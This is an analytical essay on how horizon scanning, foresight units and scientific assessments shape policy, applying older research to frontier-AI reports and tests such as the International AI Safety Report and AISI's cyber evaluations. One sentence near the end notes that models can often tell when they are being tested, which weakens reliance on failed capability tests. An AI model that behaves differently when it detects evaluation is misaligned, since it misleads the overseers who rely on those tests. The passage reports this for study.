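In 2012 the British cabinet secretary, Jeremy Heywood, commissioned a review of how departments did horizon scanning. Jon Day, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, carried it out, and the government accepted all his recommendations, as Chambers reported in *New structure to help plan for long term* (2013).

Day told MPs that he had expected to find a shortage of trained people, but the problem was instead that horizon scanners mostly chose their own subjects (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2013). They had no particular reader in mind, so the people who might have used their work often could not understand it. They threw finished reports "over the wall" to policy officials, and nobody had to follow them up.

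Day's best example was *Global Strategic Trends*, a long study by a Ministry of Defence think tank. He thought it was of the highest quality, but most of the rest of the government "hadn't the faintest idea it existed". He also cited a senior academic's estimate that the government had tried to revive this kind of work nine or ten times since the 1950s and failed every time.

His remedy was to write papers of five or six pages for a group of top officials under Heywood, who would commission the work themselves. According to the UK Parliament's *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views* (2014), MPs objected that the new groups consisted entirely of civil servants. They also thought the Foresight Unit in the Government Office for Science had influenced policy so little mainly because it sat in the business department and not at the centre of government. The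 centre then became more involved. *Written evidence from the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science* describes a coordination team that the two bodies hosted jointly.

The School of International Futures (SOIF), an outside organisation that advises governments and companies on foresight, doubted that this would be enough. In *Will the UK Government's new Horizon Scanning programme work?*, it expected officials to keep using the work only occasionally. It said any formal mechanism would challenge the authority of senior policy officials, but without one, foresight would influence only "the poorly defended margins".

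Day's review was one senior official's judgement, and the MPs had for years wanted the Government Office for Science moved to the centre of government before they offered its location as the explanation. Still, Day had been a customer for horizon scanning himself and had little reason to exaggerate his colleagues' failures. His complaint about follow-up also fits the 2030 AI scenarios, which departments reportedly asked for often, although there is no published example of a plan that changed because of them.

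### Comparisons between countries

The Government Office for Science later paid for a wider comparison, the School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021). Researchers reviewed the literature, held a workshop with leading practitioners, and interviewed people about Canada, Finland, Malaysia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Policymakers told them foresight was valuable, but the researchers found it much harder to connect a piece of foresight work to a specific change in policy. They thought this was almost inevitable, since the benefits of long-term thinking arrive long after the work.

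The School of International Futures found that successful foresight systems involved policymakers in the work, so that they felt some ownership of it. All the countries it studied except the United States had a central foresight unit. In some places, a visible champion kept the work going when there was little demand for it. Even so, in most governments foresight achieved less than it could have. For example, many exercises before 2020 named pandemics as a major danger, but governments neither acted on the warning nor kept their attention on it.

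These findings need caution because the researchers picked countries that already took foresight seriously. Even if all eight had champions, that would not show that champions make foresight succeed, because governments where it failed might have had them too. The organisation also sells help with foresight. Its best evidence of impact is that Singapore, which has long-established foresight units, recovered from the global financial crisis faster than other nations, but there are many other possible reasons for that.

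One difficulty is that foresight has several purposes. Da Costa, Warnke and colleagues set out six functions in 2008, drawing on FORLEARN, a project in which practitioners learned from each other's experience. One is to make a policy system better at handling long-term problems. Another is symbolic, showing the public that policy rests on rational information. Da Costa and colleagues also discuss the tensions that arise when one exercise is meant to serve more than one function. Ministers used the Bletchley papers both to inform a summit and to show that the government took the danger seriously.

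### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

The most thorough research concerns the environment. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) introduces a book of nine case studies from a multi-year programme. Two follow scientific assessments in international negotiations, four look at their effects on countries, and three look at local decision-makers, such as farmers in Zimbabwe deciding whether to plant according to El Niño forecasts.

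The team began by examining the content of reports and how close the writers were to the people who used them. Halfway through, they decided that the reports were "not the right focus of attention" in almost every case. Influence seemed to depend on the long process around a report, in which scientists, officials and other interested people argue about the problem and learn from each other. They also concluded that getting the science right was only one of three conditions:

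- **Relevance**, which they call salience, means that potential users think the information bears on a decision they have to make.
- **Credibility** means that users believe the information, because they trust the data, the methods and the reviewers.
- **Legitimacy** means that users think the process was fair and took account of the people with a stake in it.

Each audience judges all three for itself, so the same report can be legitimate in one country and suspect in another. Clark and colleagues thought that an assessment had to reach some minimum on all three to have influence, and that even this was no guarantee. Improving one can damage another. If organisers fill a panel with the most eminent scientists, for instance, its credibility may rise, but governments whose experts were left out may trust it less. *Information as Influence*, an earlier paper by Clark, Mitchell and colleagues,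 treats the rules on who takes part and what an assessment covers as the main tools for managing these conflicts.

The three conditions plausibly explain several AI cases. The International AI Safety Report probably does well on credibility and legitimacy, because respected scientists write it and governments of very different kinds nominate its advisory panel. It is less relevant to any particular decision, because it makes no recommendations. AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview was highly relevant to ministers who had to respond to Anthropic's announcement. The American testing framework may have a legitimacy problem, because companies had to follow rules that they could read but not take with them.

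However, these are guesses about what users thought, and nobody has published interviews that would check them. A report's lack of relevance can't explain why nobody acted on it if the inaction is the only evidence that it lacked relevance.

### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a different explanation in 1984, when he described how issues reach the top of the American political agenda. He saw problems, proposals and politics as three streams that mostly run separately. Specialists work on their proposals for years, whether or not anyone has a use for them. A *policy window* is a short period in which the three streams meet. For example, one might open when a ferry sinks, engineers already have a design for safer doors, and a new transport minister wants to show that she can act. If the engineers publish the same design two years earlier or later, the government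 may not adopt it.

The environmental cases provide some support. A 1985 assessment from a meeting in Villach, Austria, transformed the international debate on climate change after several earlier assessments had not. Assessments of acid rain gradually gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe. According to Clark and colleagues, the researchers who studied these two cases largely credited changes in the political setting. In Eastern Europe, they gave little credit to changes in the assessments themselves.

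People usually recognise policy windows in hindsight. Something is always happening in politics, so almost any decision can look as if an event made it possible. The idea is easier to test if one asks whether much the same evidence had been available earlier without effect.

### Five predictions

The older research supports at least five predictions about reports on frontier AI:

1. Conceptual use will be commoner than direct use. Weiss argued this in the 1970s, and the School of International Futures' difficulty in tracing specific policy changes is consistent with it. The environmental research also contains an example, since projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on coastal policy in Maine and Hawaii but contributed to slower changes in both states.
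2. A report tied to a scheduled decision will have more influence than one without such a link. This follows from Weiss's conditions for direct use and from Day's complaint about work that nobody had asked for.
3. A named sponsor with power will matter more than the quality of the report. *Global Strategic Trends* had quality without a sponsor, and MPs blamed the Foresight Unit's distance from the centre for its weak influence.
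4. Outside events will determine when governments act, and the steady growth of evidence will matter less. This is the main lesson of Kingdon's windows.
5. Decision-makers who take part in producing a report will use it more. Both the environmental researchers and the School of International Futures recommend such participation.

In the table, "fits" means that a case turned out as the prediction would suggest, and "against" means that it turned out otherwise.

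| Case | 1. Conceptual use is commoner | 2. A scheduled decision helps | 3. A sponsor matters more than quality | 4. Events determine the timing | 5. Participants use reports more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley papers | Fits. Officials reused the papers' definitions, and nobody has established direct use. | Cannot tell. The papers had a summit to inform, but ministers had already announced several decisions. | Cannot tell. Sunak presented the papers, but he had chosen much of his policy before they appeared. | Fits. AI scientists issued public warnings shortly before Sunak announced the summit. | Cannot tell. The same government wrote the papers and took the decisions. |
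| California's SB 53 | Mixed. The international report supplied terms, while the California Report changed provisions. | Fits. The California Report came out while a bill was pending and helped to shape it. | Cannot tell. The governor's own report had more influence, but it was also the one with recommendations. | Fits. The 2024 veto created the demand for evidence. | Against. Assembly staff quoted the international report at length without having worked on it. |
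| Later summits, EU Code and UN panel | Fits. The UN panel adopted the term "evidence dilemma", and no known decision followed. | Against. Editions came out shortly before three summits, but governments' promises became less specific. | Cannot tell. Many governments backed the report, but no single leader had to act on it. | Fits. New hosts and a new US administration explain the changes better than the evidence does. | Against. Governments had nominees on the advisory panel, and the promises still became weaker. |
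| AISI's cyber tests | Against. Ministers and the NCSC quickly used specific results in their warnings. | Against. The results travelled fast although nobody had scheduled a decision. | Cannot tell. AISI had a minister behind it, but it also had results that nobody else could supply. | Fits. Ministers put the hacking trend in a public letter only after Anthropic's announcement. | Fits. The NCSC helped to review the Zero Energy range and issued a warning the day the results came out. |
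| US model releases | Cannot tell. The government has not published the test results. | Cannot tell. Officials had releases to decide on, but the tests may have been a formality. | Cannot tell. Outsiders cannot judge the quality of unpublished tests. | Fits. A report from Amazon set off the June restrictions. | Cannot tell. Officials may or may not have asked the government's own testers first. |
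| Missing UK law | Fits. Burnham repeated AISI's warning to MPs but proposed no bill for developers. | Cannot tell. Two King's Speeches offered fixed dates, but nobody wrote a report for either. | Against. Kyle wanted a bill and ran AISI's department, and no bill appeared. | Mixed. Incidents revived talk of a law in autumn 2026 but have not produced one. | Against. AISI belonged to the department responsible for the bill, and ministers still put it off. |

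The prediction about events matches the cases best, with five that fit and one mixed result, but it is also the easiest to satisfy, for the reason already given. AISI's hacking tests support it most convincingly, because the institute had measured most of the acceleration by February but ministers wrote to businesses only after Anthropic's announcement. The test of Mythos Preview also gave ministers new evidence, so the announcement may not be the only reason they acted.

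Conceptual use does seem more common, though the public record may exaggerate this because it records borrowed phrases better than the effects of confidential tests. AISI's tests are the clear exception, and they met Weiss's conditions for direct use fairly well.

The poor result for scheduled decisions is more surprising. The people who planned the International AI Safety Report around the summits evidently expected the timing to help. The prediction may still hold for bills, which need a vote, because a summit can consist of speeches and declarations without obliging anyone to decide anything. Questions from businesses about Mythos Preview put more pressure on ministers than a summit date had.

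The prediction about sponsors is almost untestable in these cases. Five of its six cells are marked "cannot tell", mostly because powerful sponsors and good evidence occurred together. Kyle is the one apparent counterexample. The prediction could never be wrong if a sponsor counted as powerful only when he succeeded, which is the problem with replying that Kyle was not powerful enough because he lacked the prime minister's backing. A proper test would need two reports of similar quality and content with different sponsors. The two California reports come closest, but only one contained recommendations.

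The prediction about participation fits these cases worst, probably because the AI reports involved a weaker kind of participation than the environmental researchers had in mind. The governments' nominees to the International AI Safety Report only commented on drafts, whereas Clark and colleagues meant repeated exchanges with decision-makers. But British ministers did have that kind of contact with AISI, and no law resulted. Working closely with scientists may help officials understand a danger without making them more willing to accept the drawbacks of a remedy.

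### The comparison with the climate panel

Politicians often say that AI needs its own version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) describes favourably how that panel works and argues that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, should take on a similar task for AI. He contributed to both the International AI Safety Report and the California Report.

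The United Nations set up the IPCC in 1988, and it has published six full assessments. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses the authors for their expertise and for balance between regions, disciplines and institutions. Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. The authors try to reach agreement through discussion, not voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty with standard terms tied to fixed ranges of probability. Outside reviewers then read several drafts.

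Bommasani distinguishes *evidence synthesis* from *consensus formation*, which are often confused. Evidence synthesis collects and weighs existing research, and he considers the International AI Safety Report the best example for AI. Consensus formation gets a scientific community to work out what it collectively believes, and in his view nobody was doing that for AI policy when he wrote, shortly before the UN created its own panel. An official who wants to delay can quote the disagreements that a synthesis records, while an agreed position from the whole field is harder to dismiss. But a better process cannot produce agreement that researchers don't have, and AI researchers disagree about the probability of losing control of AI far more than climate scientists disagree about the cause of warming.

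The IPCC's share of the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize is evidence of esteem, but its achievements are harder to establish than its reputation suggests. Bommasani writes that its reports have been closely tied to the Kyoto protocol, which set binding emission targets for developed countries, and to the Paris agreement. He credits the panel with changing international practices in ways that improved the climate. The reports and agreements are linked in time, but that link would not satisfy the four questions for a documented case without more evidence, because governments had other reasons to negotiate and chose when to do so.

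The influence of these assessments also has clear limits. One of the environmental case studies found that global assessments of climate and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries, even though the science was the same. The Villach assessment transformed the debate three years before the IPCC existed, so the panel was not solely responsible for putting climate change on the agenda. The world emits far more carbon dioxide now than when the panel published its first assessment in 1990, though emissions might have risen even faster without it. The panel's assessments are large, trusted and well organised, and have informed a treaty process for more than thirty years, but governments have done much less than the findings seem to justify.

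This is a reason to doubt that the UN's AI panel will lead to strong rules. The IPCC also has an advantage over the AI panel, because countries use its reports in regular negotiations under a climate convention, while the UN dialogue on AI has no treaty to negotiate.

Other environmental bodies may be better models for AI testing. Clark and colleagues mention scientific committees that recommend catch quotas to the countries in a fisheries agreement. These committees answer a narrow question for people who have to set a quota. AISI's tests resemble this work more than they resemble a climate assessment, but no agreement obliges anyone to decide what happens when a model does alarmingly well.

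### How AI may differ

The older research mostly deals with slow problems. Day's definition of horizon scanning covers issues beyond the current parliament, and the School of International Futures expects benefits to appear years later. But an AI test result can be out of date within months. For example, AISI's estimate of how fast hacking ability was growing changed twice between December 2025 and April 2026. Measurements like this are less likely to influence policy by the slow, indirect route that Weiss described, because they may be wrong by the time they reach officials. A description of the problem lasts longer, which may be why the term "evidence dilemma" has spread so widely while particular measurements have not.

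Faster reporting is an obvious answer, and the Key Updates to the International AI Safety Report are one attempt at it. Britain's foresight staff had reached a similar conclusion by 2013. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that his office could improve on working for two years and then publishing a single report, and that it would publish results along the way.

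A second difference is that AI testers depend on companies. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but AISI needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. Developers also brief officials directly, which makes it harder to separate their influence from that of a government test. Clark and colleagues excluded confidential advice from their definition of an assessment, so their conclusions may not apply to the unpublished American tests of 2026.

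Test results also often concern one named product, which makes them easier to use directly than a finding about sea levels. But one company then loses money while its competitors gain, and people will suspect political motives, as some did when the US government restricted Anthropic's models.

It is often unclear how a government should respond to a test result. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes may still not be dangerous. For example, a model that answers difficult biology questions may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests first deciding what evidence would persuade policymakers to intervene, then designing a test to look for it, such as a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon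 with a model's help. His confidence about failed tests looks too high now that models can often tell when they are being tested. His advice to design tests around a decision is still good, and is close to what Day told the British government about horizon scanning.

Better methods would help too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments companies made in Seoul all call for risk assessments but mostly leave the methods undefined. Nuclear safety has had a more established method since 1975, when an American study of reactors broke a catastrophic accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. This works when engineers can list the ways a machine may fail, which nobody can yet do for a general-purpose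 AI system.

There is no settled method for testing AI, which limits how directly policy can use the results. A law could tie a decision to a test score, the way US law ties seats in Congress to the census, only if experts agreed on how to run the test and what score was too high. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation and *tiered disclosure*, which gives different audiences different amounts of detail. These measures could let a parliamentary committee or an outside auditor check whether a secret test supported a decision, without publishing instructions for an attack.

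### How much the scores can bear

Six cases is a very small sample, and the cases are not independent. Three mainly concern the British government, so if an unusual feature of British politics explains one of those results, it may explain all three. The International AI Safety Report and its authors also appear in several cases.

Five of the six cases attracted attention because they left documents or led to a visible decision, while the sixth, the missing British law, is in the table because nothing happened. Dozens of governments received the International AI Safety Report, and most of them have probably never cited it in a law or changed a policy because of it. The reports would look less influential if the table included those governments, and more influential if it included confidential tests that changed a company's plans.

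Scoring the predictions after the event is probably the most serious weakness, since anyone who knows how a case ended can usually find a reason why it had to end that way. The choice of predictions has the same problem. Clark and colleagues also suggested that an assessment has less influence when it competes with other sources of information, and that assessors get better with practice. A table based on those ideas might have given a different impression. They described their book as exploring propositions that other scholars could test later, so even the older research is more tentative than a list of predictions makes it look.

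A fairer test would start before the outcome is known, as researchers could do with the UN dialogue's meeting in New York in May 2027. If a scheduled decision helps, delegates should agree on something that they can trace to a specific finding. If events matter more, the outcome will depend mainly on what AI systems and the companies that make them have done in the preceding weeks. Researchers could write down both predictions now and ask people who haven't seen them to judge the result.
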